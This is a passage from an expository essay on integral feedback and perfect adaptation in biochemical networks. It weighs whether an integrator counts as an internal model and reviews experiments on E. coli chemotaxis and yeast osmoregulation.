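As Briat and Khammash report, Gupta and Khammash proved that a network must contain an integrator if it adapts perfectly and its set point depends on only two reaction rates. In deterministic networks, which ignore random fluctuations, one species can be enough. When fluctuations are included, the integrator must involve an antithetic pair, so it needs at least two. The number of species required therefore depends on whether molecules are few enough for chance to matter, even when the disturbances are the same.

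*Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, by Hirono, Gupta and Khammash, sets out the deterministic case in more detail. If the network is stable and its set point depends on exactly two reaction parameters, the integrator is a weighted sum of concentrations. Every reaction except the two that determine the set point must leave that sum unchanged. The sum therefore changes at the rate

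κr₁ − r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the rates of the two special reactions and κ is a positive constant. In the antithetic controller, the weights are 1 for Z₁ and −1 for Z₂, κ is 1, and the two reactions are those that make Z₁ and Z₂. This conclusion is much more specific than Sontag's, whose general theorem allows an arbitrary curved change of coordinates. A chemist could calculate the weights from a list of reactions without knowing how fast most of them run.

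The ratio of the two special reactions' rates can also depend only on the regulated species. The self-copying controller meets this condition only because v copies itself and breaks down at rates both proportional to v. If the breakdown rate were proportional to v² instead, the resting value of y would depend on v, and adaptation would fail. Hirono and colleagues consider such dependence on exact rate laws a weakness in biology. Crowding inside a cell can change how reaction rates depend on concentrations, so measurements in a test tube may not apply there.

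Their main theorem therefore covers adaptation that survives any change in the rate laws, provided the network stays stable. It also assumes constant disturbances, no random fluctuations and a steady state in which every species is present. Under these assumptions, each case of adaptation to a change in one parameter corresponds to a particular kind of subnetwork, called a buffering structure. Such a subnetwork must include every reaction that has one of its species as a reactant. It must also have an index of zero, where the index is

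reactions − species − cycles + conserved totals

A cycle is a combination of the subnetwork's reactions that leaves every amount unchanged. A conserved total is a weighted sum of amounts that stays constant under every reaction in the whole network, and it counts if it involves the subnetwork's species.

For the antithetic version of the numerical loop, the calculation covers two species, Z₁ and Z₂, and four reactions: Z₁ and Z₂ annihilate each other, Z₁ produces the regulated species, the regulated species drains away, and an outside source supplies more of it, which is the disturbance. There are two cycles, since the regulated species can drain away after either kind of production, and no conserved totals. The index is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so changing the rate of any of these four reactions leaves the resting value of y unchanged. The calculation uses no rate constants. The linear feedforward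 circuit could not pass such a test, because a slight curve in the response of x to d would make the cancellation inexact.

Araujo and Liotta instead begin with a network that has one input and one output, and ask which arrangements of nodes and arrows allow the output to adapt without tuning. They assume nothing in advance about the number of nodes or the rate laws. Size matters because cell signalling can involve hundreds or thousands of proteins, whereas until recently every known design had fewer than five interacting molecules, as they point out in a later article, *Only a topological method can identify all possible network structures* (2023).

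Araujo and Liotta found that every such network is built from two kinds of module. An opposer module contains a feedback loop with at least one node whose rate of change, at rest, does not depend on its own amount. In the numerical loop, z is such a node because it does not appear in its own rate equation. The antithetic controller is an opposer module in which two nodes work together. A balancer module has at least two parallel routes that split and later rejoin. Nodes along these routes settle at levels in fixed relation to the signal at the split, much as x settles at d in the sniffer. The node where the routes meet then settles at a value that does not depend on the input. Araujo and Liotta describe both kinds of module as computing integrals, so their result doesn't imply that an adapting network must contain feedback.

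Their theorem gives a clue for finding integrators. Opposer nodes never themselves adapt, so an experimenter can look for a molecule whose level changes permanently when the stimulus does, as z moves from 10 to 14. The clue isn't decisive, because x in the linear feedforward circuit also changes permanently.

Some chemical systems adapt without anything resembling a dedicated controller. *The adaptation property in non-equilibrium chemical systems* (2026) shows this for connected networks with detailed balance, in which every reaction can settle into running equally fast in both directions. If such a network exchanges at least one substance with its surroundings, at least one substance in it adapts unless the parameters are finely tuned. Finding one adapting substance in a large network is therefore weak evidence that the cell has machinery for regulating that substance.

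### What adaptation leaves open

The theorems give only the minimum structure a system must have. A controller with two integrators, like the one built for ramps, also brings y back to 10 after every step, so adaptation to steps can't show that a system has only one. To find out whether the system stores a slope, an experimenter has to apply ramps. Adaptation in y also implies nothing about machinery that never affects y. For instance, a cell could contain an elaborate record of temperature with no effect on y, and no theorem about the regulation of y would reveal it.

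Perfect adaptation puts almost no constraint on speed. In the numerical loop, any positive k gives perfect adaptation. With k = 0.25 the error dies away over a few units of time, but with k = 0.01 the last part of the error takes about 100 units to shrink by a factor of 2.7. These theorems assume stability, so an integrator doesn't guarantee it. Hancock and Oyarzún (2021) note that antithetic control can lead to oscillations. Briat and Khammash give an example in which the deterministic equations oscillate indefinitely while the average over many noisy cells settles at the set point.

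What determines the set point also varies. In the antithetic controller, the set point is the ratio of two production rates, so μ = 2.5 with θ = 0.25 gives the same value as μ = 25 with θ = 2.5. In the sniffer, four rate constants determine it together, and no single component represents it.

Adaptation does not determine the wiring or the molecules either. Feedback loops and feedforward circuits can both adapt to step changes, and an antithetic pair can be made of proteins or RNA. *Perfect adaptation in biology* (2021) presents this freedom as useful because the shared constraints let biologists "look past implementation details". A biologist who needs those details, for example to choose a drug target, has to find them by altering the candidate molecules.

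## Is an integrator a model of its environment?

Even when a biologist has found the integrator in an adapting cell and knows its equation, whether to call it a model of the cell's environment is partly a matter of definition. But people draw further conclusions from the word "model". *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) gives the example of Seligman and colleagues, who in 2013 cited Conant and Ashby's theorem as proof that the brain needs an internal model. By "model" they meant something that can form expectations and simulate possible futures. The integrator in the numerical loop has only one variable, z.

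### A map that respects the dynamics

Wonham defines a model by a mapping in his version of the principle for plain sets and functions. At each time step, one rule takes the outside world from its current state to the next, and another does the same for the controller. The mapping assigns a controller state to every state of the world. It respects the dynamics if moving the world one step and then applying the mapping gives the same controller state as applying the mapping and then moving the controller one step. Someone who knew the mapping could then follow the world by watching the controller.

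Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, rebuilt this result to find out which assumption does what. For systems that receive no inputs, they call one system a model of another if such a map exists and is surjective, which means that every state of the model corresponds to at least one state of the thing modelled. Several states of the world may share one state of the model, so the model can be a simplification. They list four assumptions behind the usual theorem:

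1. The whole system consists of an environment that nothing else affects, a plant, and a controller that observes the plant.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually enters a set of target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller runs by itself, so that its next state depends only on its present one.
4. Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

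The numerical loop meets the first assumption. It meets the second if we ignore the small remaining error, which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. It meets the third because dz/dt is zero when y is 10. Baltieri and colleagues consider the third assumption strong because noise can break it. A controller that has to keep y between 9 and 11 while random shocks push y around must keep reacting even when y is inside that range.

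From the first three assumptions, they prove that the settled controller models the whole settled system, including the plant and the controller itself. To conclude that it models the environment alone, they need the fourth assumption, which they call "hard to motivate in practice". Wonham makes the same assumption and calls it internal stability. He compares the environment to an orchestra, and the plant and controller to an "attentive but passive audience".

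The fourth assumption can fail if we change the loss term in the numerical loop from −y to −gy, where g is a constant drain rate. At rest, the action has to make up for both the loss and the disturbance, so z settles at 10g − d. If g is 1 in every cell, d alone determines z, and the assumption holds. But if g differs between cells, the same disturbance produces different values of z, as it did when the drain rate doubled in the first section. Under the weaker theorem, which still applies, z models a combination of the drain rate and the disturbance. Wonham avoids this problem by fixing the parameters first, which gives a separate map for each drain rate, but z doesn't indicate which map to use. Biologists care about robust adaptation because such rates do vary, so the fourth assumption is least plausible in the cases where the principle is of most interest.

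The environment in these theorems is an abstraction too. Baltieri and colleagues recall that Wonham called it a "convenient fiction", a way for a designer or analyst to specify which disturbances the controller must overcome. For step disturbances, this specification is dw/dt = 0. If the integrator resembles anything, it resembles this equation, which leaves out whatever caused the disturbance.

The resemblance is also very easy to achieve. A constant disturbance and a settled integrator both stay the same from one step to the next. The map that sends d to 10 − d therefore respects the dynamics, but so does any other map, including those that send d to 10 + d, to d³, or always to 7. The condition requires of the controller only that z stay constant when the error is zero, which is true of any integrator by definition and of any object that never changes. A system with only one state even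 counts as a model of any environment without inputs, including a changing one, because it has no other state to move to. Baltieri and colleagues accept that their definition has trivial instances.

Wonham's version is stricter because his map must be injective, meaning that different states of the world must correspond to different states of the controller. This excludes the brick and the map that sends everything to 7. For constant disturbances, though, injectivity repeats his assumption of detectability, which is that the state of the outside world can be worked out from the sequence of controller states during perfect regulation. A resting controller stays at one value, so detectability already requires different disturbances to leave it at different values. The two copies of the loop in the first section give a better reason to believe this, since they had different disturbances and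 the same y and so needed different actions. That argument relies on the effect of d on y and does not require the integrator to resemble the signal generator.

The structural definition works better when the disturbance changes over time. If the disturbance is a sine wave with a period of 12.6, the generator's state moves around a circle, and a controller whose states correspond one to one with points on that circle must go around at the same rate, which an engineer could check. A defender of the definition can therefore say that it is a demanding test in general and that constant disturbances are its easiest case. But the easiest case is the one that matters here, because biologists usually apply step disturbances, which are constant after the step.

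*The Algorithmic Regulator* replaces the map with a test based on data compression. A regulator is good if it makes the record of the regulated quantity more compressible than a baseline record, such as the temperature of a room over time with the heater off. A lasting gap in compressibility implies that the regulator shares computable structure with the world, which here includes both the plant and the source of the disturbances. This avoids the problem with the fourth assumption. However, a single step gives the test little data. Without control, y goes from 10 to 6 and stays there, which is about as easy to compress as the dip and recovery seen with control. Only a long series of unpredictable steps could produce a substantial gap.

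### Beliefs attributed from outside

Many cognitive scientists use "model" for a set of beliefs that a system revises as evidence arrives. Statisticians call this process Bayesian filtering when the beliefs are about something that keeps changing. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) sets out when an observer may describe a physical system as doing this. The observer assigns a belief to each internal state. The assignment is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one Bayes' rule gives. The paper proves that, for deterministic machines, consistency at each step implies consistency over a whole sequence of inputs.

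Baltieri and colleagues use this idea to connect the internal model principle to Bayesian reasoning. They replace probabilities with sets of possibilities, so the belief assigned to a controller state is the set of all world states that the map sends to it. With the drain rate fixed at 1, z = 14 corresponds to the belief that d is −4. They prove that every model in their structural sense has a filtering interpretation of this kind if neither system receives inputs.

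The filter they obtain is strange because it ignores its observations. As they point out, the same prior leads to the same posterior whatever the observation. Once the loop has settled, the observations provide no new information anyway, since y is 10 at every step. Information about d entered the loop earlier, during the recovery, which the theorem does not cover.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* presents a theorem that can be applied to the recovery. It starts with an agent, an environment and a "good set" of joint states that an observer treats as the agent's goal. A regulating set is a non-empty subset of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. When the agent is in a given internal state, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the regulating set. These beliefs update consistently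 because each joint state in the regulating set leads to another in the same set. The theorem allows for forgetting, so a new belief may include more possibilities than the evidence requires. It needs none of the four assumptions above.

To apply the theorem to the numerical loop, we need a regulating set. With k = 0.25 and a constant d, consider the quantity

V = (y − 10)²/4 + (z + d − 10)²

Its rate of change works out as −(y − 10)²/2, so V never increases, and the loop can't leave the set of states in which V is at most 16. Just after d drops from 0 to −4, V is exactly 16, so this set covers the whole recovery. An observer who chooses it attributes to the state z = 10 the belief that d is between −4 and 4, and to z = 14 the belief that d is between −8 and 0. The range moves down as z rises, and z rises because y is low, so here the belief does respond to evidence. (The theorem concerns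 discrete steps, but sampling the loop at regular intervals preserves these sets.)

A different observer could choose only the settled states, in which V is 0. Then z = 14 corresponds to the exact belief that d is −4, but the interpretation no longer covers the recovery. The first observer's belief covers the recovery but never gets narrower, even long after the loop has settled. That observer also has to count every y from 2 to 18 as good. Nothing in the loop makes one choice correct. The paper accepts this and describes a model as part of a stance an observer can take towards a system, although the patterns in its behaviour that make the stance possible are real.

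The theorem applies to every good regulator, including a doorstop, which is the paper's own example. A doorstop has one state and no dynamics, so its belief is always the same set. The paper says it may not be a good idea to take this interpretation seriously, and contrasts the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes with every clue. The insulated system from the second section, whose fixed action keeps y at 10 whatever d does, is like the doorstop, and its belief can be that d might be anything. The integrator is between the doorstop and the detective, because its attributed beliefs change with the evidence but concern very little.

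An observer outside the system therefore can't use this theorem to infer its internal structure. "Every good regulator has a model" is true in a sense that applies even to doorstops, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the model is trivial. The model also doesn't have to describe the agent's actual surroundings. The same integrator would also regulate y in an environment with a drain rate of 2, where z = 14 corresponds to the belief that d is 6.

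### The integrator as an estimator

A stronger case for beliefs comes from asking what a good statistician would do in the controller's place. Suppose that the controller acts at intervals long enough for y to settle each time. With a drain rate of 1, y settles at u + d, so each reading is

y = u + d + measurement error

Suppose also that d drifts at random, moving up or down by a small unpredictable amount between readings. Let m be the controller's estimate of d just before a reading. To cancel the disturbance as well as it can, the controller sets u = 10 − m. Substituting this into the first equation gives

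y − 10 = (d − m) + measurement error

So the regulation error measures how wrong the estimate was, with some noise added. The standard method for such problems is the Kalman filter, which is the exact Bayesian answer when the drift and the measurement errors follow bell curves. After running for a while, it corrects its estimate by a fixed fraction K of each surprise:

new m = old m + K(y − 10)

Now write z for the action, 10 − m. The same rule becomes

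new z = old z + K(10 − y)

which is an integrator in discrete time. Under these assumptions, the action of the best estimator-based controller is the accumulated error.

The derivation also explains the gain. The best K satisfies

K²/(1 − K) = (variance of the drift per step) / (variance of the measurement error)

so a gain of 0.25 is right when the measurement error has 12 times the variance of the drift. If d suddenly drops to −4 and the readings happen to contain no error, y reads 6, 7, 7.75 and 8.31, while the estimate goes from 0 to −1, −1.75 and −2.31. Each reading removes a quarter of the remaining mistake. When y does not have time to settle between readings, the filter has to predict y as well, and it accumulates the difference between the reading and the prediction. The numerical loop is a simplified version of that filter.

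This is probably the best argument for calling an integrator a model. It makes Sontag's phrase about a "best guess" precise and shows that accumulating error is a sensible way to learn about something that wanders. But the rule is also consistent with many other explanations. Any two variances with the same ratio lead to the same K, and an engineer could choose K by trial and error without using Bayes' rule. The integrator also stores an estimate without storing its uncertainty, so it can't correct faster when the estimate is less certain.

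The loop also regulates perfectly when its estimate of d is wrong. If the drain rate doubles while d is −4, z settles at 24, which would make the estimate 10 − 24 = −14. That is off by 10, yet y still returns exactly to its set point, so an accurate estimate of d can't be what explains the loop's success. A defender of the estimator reading can reasonably reply that the estimate is correct if we take it to cover everything that pushes y off balance, not just d. With y at 10, the doubled drain removes 10 more units than before, which together with the disturbance of −4 comes to −14.

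### Rocks, clocks and Watt's governor

Thobani thinks that the structural definition counts far too many things as models. His first example is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over ground that gradually flattens out. The ground is the environment, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. Regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level. The length of the spring corresponds to the height of the ground, and Thobani shows that this system satisfies both the assumptions and the conclusion of Wonham's theorem. But the spring gets all its information about the ground from the ground itself, moment by moment, so nobody could use it to predict the terrain ahead.

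Requiring that the environment not act on the controller during perfect regulation would rule out the spring, but not Thobani's next example. A radioactive rock lies on a beach, where waves arrive at regular intervals and alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach. If the first wave is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. Either way, no later wave moves it. The rock's radioactivity serves as a clock, so its location and radioactivity together determine whether the current wave is high or low. Thobani groups the rock's states by the wave that accompanies them, which gives a one-to-one correspondence between the groups and the waves. The rock therefore "models" the waves, although it does not use the correspondence.

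Thobani adds that a person couldn't use the rock to predict the waves either. The clock never repeats a state, so sorting its states into "high" and "low" would require an infinite list unless the states in each group had something else in common. In his own example they do, because the waves alternate. It would be enough to know where the rock is and whether an even or odd number of waves has passed. The argument works better for waves with no simple pattern. This objection doesn't affect his other complaint, that the rock itself makes no use of the correspondence.

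He concludes that a model must make predictions about the target system that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. He thinks a model may also need to work offline, without constant input from that system, but he would allow this to be a matter of degree.

A related objection is that the structural definition doesn't require a causal connection. Two accurate clocks in different towns always agree, and each runs by itself, so each satisfies the definition of a model of the other. But moving the hands of one clock doesn't affect the other, and we would normally expect a change in the world to change a model of it. A theorem about settled behaviour can't guarantee that connection, because it assumes that the controller runs by itself once the error is gone.

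An integrator in a feedback loop differs from the rock and the clocks in this respect. If d changes from −4 to −6, y dips and z moves from 14 to 16. If instead someone forces z up to 20 while d stays at −4, y rises and the resulting error brings z back to 14. The loop also uses z, since z is the controller's action, and freezing it would end the adaptation. The rock's state has no effect on the waves or on anything that needs regulating. So the triviality objection succeeds against the definition but doesn't show that the integrator is a trivial case. The feedback wiring separates the integrator from the rock, and the structural definition leaves it out.

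The integrator also passes a simple version of the offline test. If it is disconnected from y so that its input is zero, z stays at 14, and y remains at 10 as long as d stays at −4. A proportional controller disconnected in the same way returns to its standing action of 10, and y falls to 6. The integrator stores information from past errors, which the bicycle spring does not. This information predicts only that the correction needed now will still be needed later, but the loop depends on that prediction and performs badly when it is false, as with the ramps and rhythms in the first section.

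Philosophers had a similar argument about the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and partly close the steam valve. In 1995, Tim van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms does not represent the speed of the engine. Bechtel answers his four arguments in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. Van Gelder says that standard explanations of the governor never mention representation, and Bechtel replies that they rely on the angle standing in for the speed, whether or not they use the word. Van Gelder says that correlation isn't enough, and Bechtel agrees but adds that the valve uses the angle, which is why Watt put the arms there. Van Gelder also objects that the angle correlates with the speed only at equilibrium, because the arms lag behind the engine. Bechtel answers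 that a representation must be able to be wrong. Finally, van Gelder holds that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why one thing can't stand in for another while also affecting it.

Bechtel has the stronger argument, partly because his conditions for representation are minimal. He requires something represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user of that information, and he readily calls the governor's representations "very low-level". The integrator meets these conditions more convincingly than the governor's arms do. The angle of the arms reflects the current speed, which is the regulated quantity itself, while the resting value of z reflects a disturbance that the controller never measures. The value of z can also be wrong, as it is just after d drops, when z is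 still 10.

Bechtel adds that the state must have the function of carrying the information, and he explains function by design or natural selection. An engineer's integrator easily meets this condition. Whether a cell's integrator does depends on the cell's evolutionary history, which no experiment on adaptation can reveal. If a chemical network adapts merely because most networks of its kind do, like some in the previous section, its integrating quantity represents nothing on this view, even if the network has the same equations as an integrator that evolution selected.

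Some writers require much more of a model. Thobani quotes McNamee and Wolpert, for whom an internal model lets an organism consider the consequences of actions without carrying them out. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats "model" as a continuum, from simple organisms whose models may be implicit in their dynamics to complex ones that make detailed predictions. It says the most important predictions concern the consequences of action. The integrator relies on one such consequence, that raising u raises y. If the effect had the opposite sign, every correction would increase the error and drive y further from its set point. This information is in the sign of k, which the loop cannot change. The loop also cannot test an action without performing it.

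### One stored value, many causes

Even if z represents something, we still have to say what. Since z rests at 10g − d, different combinations of g and d lead to the same value:

| Drain rate g | Disturbance d | Resting y | Resting z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 10 | 14 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

The integrator ends up in the same state in all three rows. In the first, something outside the system is removing y. In the second, nothing outside has changed, but y is draining faster. In the third, y is draining at twice its original rate while an outside source supplies more of it. If an integrator controlled a cow's blood calcium, it could reach the same value whether the cow ate less calcium or lost more of it in her milk.

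The controller's history would not allow it to distinguish these cases. Suppose the loop starts at rest with g = 1 and d = 0, and then either d drops to −4 or g rises to 1.4. The path of y differs slightly between the two cases, so an observer with a good recording could distinguish them. But z has to rise by 4 either way, so the errors add up to the same total, and the integrator keeps only that total. Once y is back at 10, the two cases produce identical readings, so later readings would not distinguish them either.

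Two situations that leave the same z can require different actions later. If the set point falls from 10 to 5, the new resting action is 9 if a disturbance of −4 caused the earlier trouble, and 7 if a drain rate of 1.4 did. A controller that knew g and d separately could jump to the right action at once, whereas the integrator has to find it by making errors. An experimenter can identify the cause by dividing the change in z by the change in set point. The result is the drain rate, which is 5/5 = 1 in the first case and 7/5 = 1.4 in the second. Perfect adaptation to steps doesn't require knowing g and d separately, so no theorem about adaptation implies that the controller has this knowledge.

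The integrator therefore records the correction needed, not its cause. Biologists do often describe a representation by its distant cause. Bechtel discusses cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving blobs. Researchers called these cells bug detectors because the frog reacts to their firing in a way suited to catching bugs. The same reasoning does not support saying that z detects a disturbance, because the cause matters to the frog's success but not to the loop's. A frog that snaps at a moving blob gets fed only if the blob is a bug. The loop succeeds whatever made the correction necessary, as long as the correction is the right size. Its use of z therefore lets us say that z represents, at most, the size of the correction.

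This reading agrees with the weaker theorem of Baltieri and colleagues, in which the controller models the environment and plant together, and with the defence of the estimator, whose output was accurate only when treated as an estimate of everything that pushed y off balance. The table applies each definition to the integrator in the numerical loop for step disturbances.

| Definition of "model" | Does the integrator qualify? | What limits the verdict |
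|---|---|---|
| A surjective map respects the dynamics (Baltieri and colleagues) | Yes, almost automatically | A brick qualifies too |
| The map is also one-to-one (Wonham) | Yes, if the drain rate is fixed | For constants, detectability already assumes it |
| Regulator and world share computable structure (*The Algorithmic Regulator*) | Unclear for a single step | The uncontrolled record is also easy to compress |
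| An observer can attribute consistent beliefs (*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*) | Yes, and the beliefs can respond to evidence | A doorstop qualifies trivially, and the observer chooses the beliefs |
| It does what a Bayesian estimator would do | Yes, if the disturbance drifts at random and y settles between readings | It estimates the total imbalance and stores no uncertainty |
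| One part stands in for something and another part uses it (Bechtel) | Yes, if design or selection gave it that function | It stands in for the correction needed |
| An agent can use its predictions (Thobani) | Barely | It predicts only that the same correction will be needed |
| It can simulate the consequences of actions (McNamee and Wolpert) | No | It has no way to try an action without performing it |

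## Have experimenters inferred the right mechanism from a cell's responses?

Biologists believe they have found an integrator in the bacterium *E. coli* and another in baker's yeast. They inferred each one from records of how the cell responds to stimuli, combined with knowledge of the molecules inside it. To judge the theorems, we need to know how much of each conclusion came from the responses.

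### Chemotaxis in *E. coli*

*E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by tumbles, which turn it in a random new direction. In chemotaxis, it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant is rising around it, so its runs towards food last longer. If an experimenter adds attractant everywhere and leaves it there, the cell tumbles less for a while and then goes back to its usual rate.

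Biologists knew most of the parts of the *E. coli* chemotaxis network before anyone called one of them an integrator. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme, CheA, whose activity leads to tumbling, and attractant lowers that activity. The enzyme CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which raises CheA's activity again, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Sontag considers chemotaxis networks arguably the most thoroughly studied of all signalling pathways, and says experimenters have measured most of the rate constants and protein concentrations in the *E. coli* network.

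Even so, adaptation alone did not show how the parts work together. Iglesias recalls that Koshland first explained adaptation in *E. coli* with an incoherent feedforward mechanism. Biologists now apply that mechanism mainly to cells with nuclei.

In 1997 Barkai and Leibler proposed a model whose key assumption is that CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors. A stripped-down version shows why this matters. Let a be the activity and m the methylation level, and suppose that CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate R:

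dm/dt = R − Sa

where S is the strength of CheB. The methylation level stays constant only when a equals R/S, so the activity returns to that value whatever the concentration of attractant. If CheB acted on all receptors alike, the equation would be dm/dt = R − Sm. Methylation would then settle at R/S however much attractant there was, and nothing would make up for the lost activity.

Experimenters can test the model without measuring methylation. Extra CheR raises R, which should change the resting activity and the speed of recovery but leave the recovery complete. In 1999, Alon and colleagues made cells produce CheR at up to about fifty times the normal level and compared the tumbling rate before a large dose of attractant with the rate after adaptation. The resting rate and the time to adapt varied widely, but the ratio of the tumbling rates before the dose and after adaptation stayed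 close to 1. A mechanism that relied on a precise balance between enzymes would have lost its accuracy.

Yi and colleagues identified the mechanism as integral feedback in 2000, starting from the model's equations. The *E. coli* model that Sontag used in the second section shows how such an integrator arises. With x₁ for receptors without attractant, x₂ for receptors with it, and u for the attractant concentration, its equations are

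dx₁/dt = c₁ − c₂x₁ + c₃x₂ − c₄x₁u

dx₂/dt = c₅ − c₆x₂ + c₄x₁u

Binding moves receptors from one pool to the other, so the terms that contain u cancel when we add the equations. The total B = x₁ + x₂ obeys

dB/dt = c₁ + c₅ − [c₂x₁ + (c₆ − c₃)x₂]

In suitable units, the bracketed term equals the receptors' activity, so dB/dt = y, where y is how far that activity is below its resting level. This works only because the two pools contribute to the bracketed term in the same proportions as to the activity. Barkai and Leibler's assumption has the same role, since it makes the loss of methyl groups depend only on activity.

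Knowing the equations does not always settle which reaction supplies the feedback. CheA also attaches phosphate to CheB, which makes CheB more effective, and Sontag says integral feedback arises through this step. But in the detailed model he gives, CheR's contribution depends only on the activity, and so does CheB's if the amount of phosphorylated CheB is fixed. Methylation would then still stop changing at only one level of activity. The phosphate step can strengthen the feedback, but the model adapts perfectly without it.

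Chemotaxis is good evidence for a particular model, but weaker evidence that theorists can discover hidden structure from behaviour, because nobody inferred methylation from perfect adaptation. The theory explained which property of a known reaction makes it an integrator. Alon and colleagues' result could have contradicted that explanation but did not.

### What a ramp can count

As the third section explained, an experimenter needs ramps rather than steps to count a system's integrators. In the numerical loop, suppose that d falls at a steady rate r. For y to stay constant, z must rise at the same rate. Since dz/dt = k(10 − y),

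10 − y = r/k

With r = 0.1 and k = 0.25, the error is 0.4, as in the first section. The proportional controller has no integrator, and its error grows throughout the ramp by a tenth of the fall in d. With a second integrator, as in the third section, the error disappears. A growing error therefore indicates no integrator, a constant error indicates one, and an error that disappears indicates at least two.

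A system without feedback wiring can give the same count of integrators. In the linear feedforward circuit of the third section, x follows d with a delay. If d rises at the rate r, x rises equally fast but stays r behind, so d − x equals r and y settles at r. The ramp leaves a constant error and correctly reveals one integrator, the difference x − y, but it doesn't show which variables affect which. A more elaborate stimulus doesn't help, because the feedforward circuit in the second section has the same transfer function as the numerical loop. From rest, those two systems respond identically to every ramp, wave or pulse.

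Slow waves give the same information as ramps. If d swings by 1 unit with a period of 126, y swings by 0.20, and doubling the period reduces y's swing to 0.10. A response to slow waves that shrinks in proportion to their frequency is another sign of a single integrator.

The count of integrators is less certain because experiments last a limited time. If the loop had a second integrator with a gain of only 0.0025, the error would take about 100 units of time to shrink by a factor of 2.7, so an experimenter who watched for 10 units would see it as constant. A leak is equally hard to detect. If z loses 1% of its value per unit of time, the error under the ramp rises by only about 0.04 in 10 units.

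The shape of the ramp also matters if the cell responds to ratios. Take the nonlinear feedforward circuit of the second section with all its constants set to 1:

dx/dt = d − x

dy/dt = d/x − y

During a steady ramp, x again stays r behind d. But as both grow, d/x approaches 1 and the error goes to zero, even though the circuit has only one integrator. If d grows exponentially, as e^(rt), then d/x settles at 1 + r and the error stays at r. An experimenter who used a steady ramp would therefore have counted two integrators, while one who used an exponential ramp would have correctly counted one.

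*E. coli* is a case of this kind. Over a wide range of concentrations, the activity in Sontag's model depends on the attractant concentration u and the methylation level m only through u × e^(−γm), where γ is a constant. After u changes, the activity returns to rest only if m changes by the change in ln u divided by γ. The methylation level therefore records the logarithm of the concentration.

In 2010, Shimizu, Tu and Berg applied exponential ramps to living cells and measured the signal inside them by fluorescence. Under such a ramp, methylation has to rise at the rate r/γ, so the activity settles at the level where the enzymes produce that rate. Each ramp therefore gives one point on the curve relating the integrator's speed to its input. Shimizu and colleagues found that the feedback is weak near the resting activity, so cells recover slowly from small disturbances. When they applied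 waves, the cells behaved as the slow-wave test requires at frequencies below about 0.006 cycles per second at 22°C and 0.018 at 32°C, or periods longer than roughly three minutes and one minute.

We learn much more about the integrator from these measurements than we could from perfect adaptation, but they depend on knowing what to measure and on a model that connects activity to methylation.

The adaptation itself is not exact. In 2014 Neumann and colleagues reported that it becomes less precise as the concentration of attractant increases. They attributed this mainly to a shortage of receptor sites where CheR can add methyl groups. A molecular integrator can saturate in this way, but the necessity theorems assume that the output returns fully after every disturbance in the class.

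### Counting integrators in yeast

A yeast cell keeps its contents more concentrated than its surroundings, which creates turgor pressure against the cell wall. Added salt draws water out, so the cell shrinks and turgor falls. A chain of enzymes then activates a protein called Hog1, which moves into the nucleus. Active Hog1 promotes production of glycerol, a small molecule that builds up in the cell and draws water back in. As turgor recovers, Hog1 leaves the nucleus.

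Biologists knew all this before they looked for an integrator. *The Dynamical Systems Properties of the HOG Signaling Cascade* (Miermont, Uhlendorf and colleagues, 2011) says that years of genetics and biochemistry had produced an "extraordinarily precise description of the key players" but had not established how the pathway behaves over time.

In *A systems-level analysis of perfect adaptation in yeast osmoregulation* (2009), Muzzey, Gómez-Uribe and colleagues tried to count and locate the pathway's integrators. They attached a fluorescent protein to Hog1 and marked the nucleus with another. They also disabled one of the two branches that activate Hog1, which prevented interference from related pathways. They kept the cells in a chamber where they could replace the liquid in less than two seconds.

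After a step increase in salt, the cells shrank within 20 seconds, and Hog1 in the nucleus peaked at about 90 seconds. After 25 minutes, both cell volume and nuclear Hog1 were back at their earlier levels, although the salt was still there. Nuclear Hog1 also returned fully to its earlier level after shocks of different strengths, and when potassium chloride or sorbitol was used instead of ordinary salt.

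To test robustness, Muzzey and colleagues reduced the production of Pbs2, the enzyme that activates Hog1. The Hog1 response was much smaller but still returned to its starting level. They concluded that these findings "require" integral feedback, and cited Yi and colleagues as having proved it necessary for robust perfect adaptation in any biological system. This claim of necessity is too strong, because the sniffer in the third section also adapts without fine tuning and has no feedback wiring. Reducing Pbs2 also doesn't exclude a feedforward mechanism, because if both opposing routes start from Hog1, less Pbs2 weakens them together and they can still cancel. The known chemistry is a better argument for feedback, since glycerol restores the turgor that the cell senses.

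With feedback established, the search for the integrator becomes more convincing. Muzzey and colleagues divided the loop into four parts:

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| H | Steps from turgor to Hog1 in the nucleus |
| D | Steps by which Hog1 promotes glycerol accumulation |
| I | Steps that promote glycerol accumulation without Hog1 |
| G | Glycerol synthesis and other reactions that affect its accumulation |

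Each of the four parts may or may not contain an integrator, which gives 16 possible layouts. The experimenters eliminated some using the rule that quantities before the last integrator in a loop adapt perfectly, while those after it do not. In the numerical loop, for example, y returns to 10 but z moves from 10 to 14. Turgor adapts in yeast, so at least one part must integrate. Hog1 also adapts, and it comes after H, so the only integrator can't be in H.

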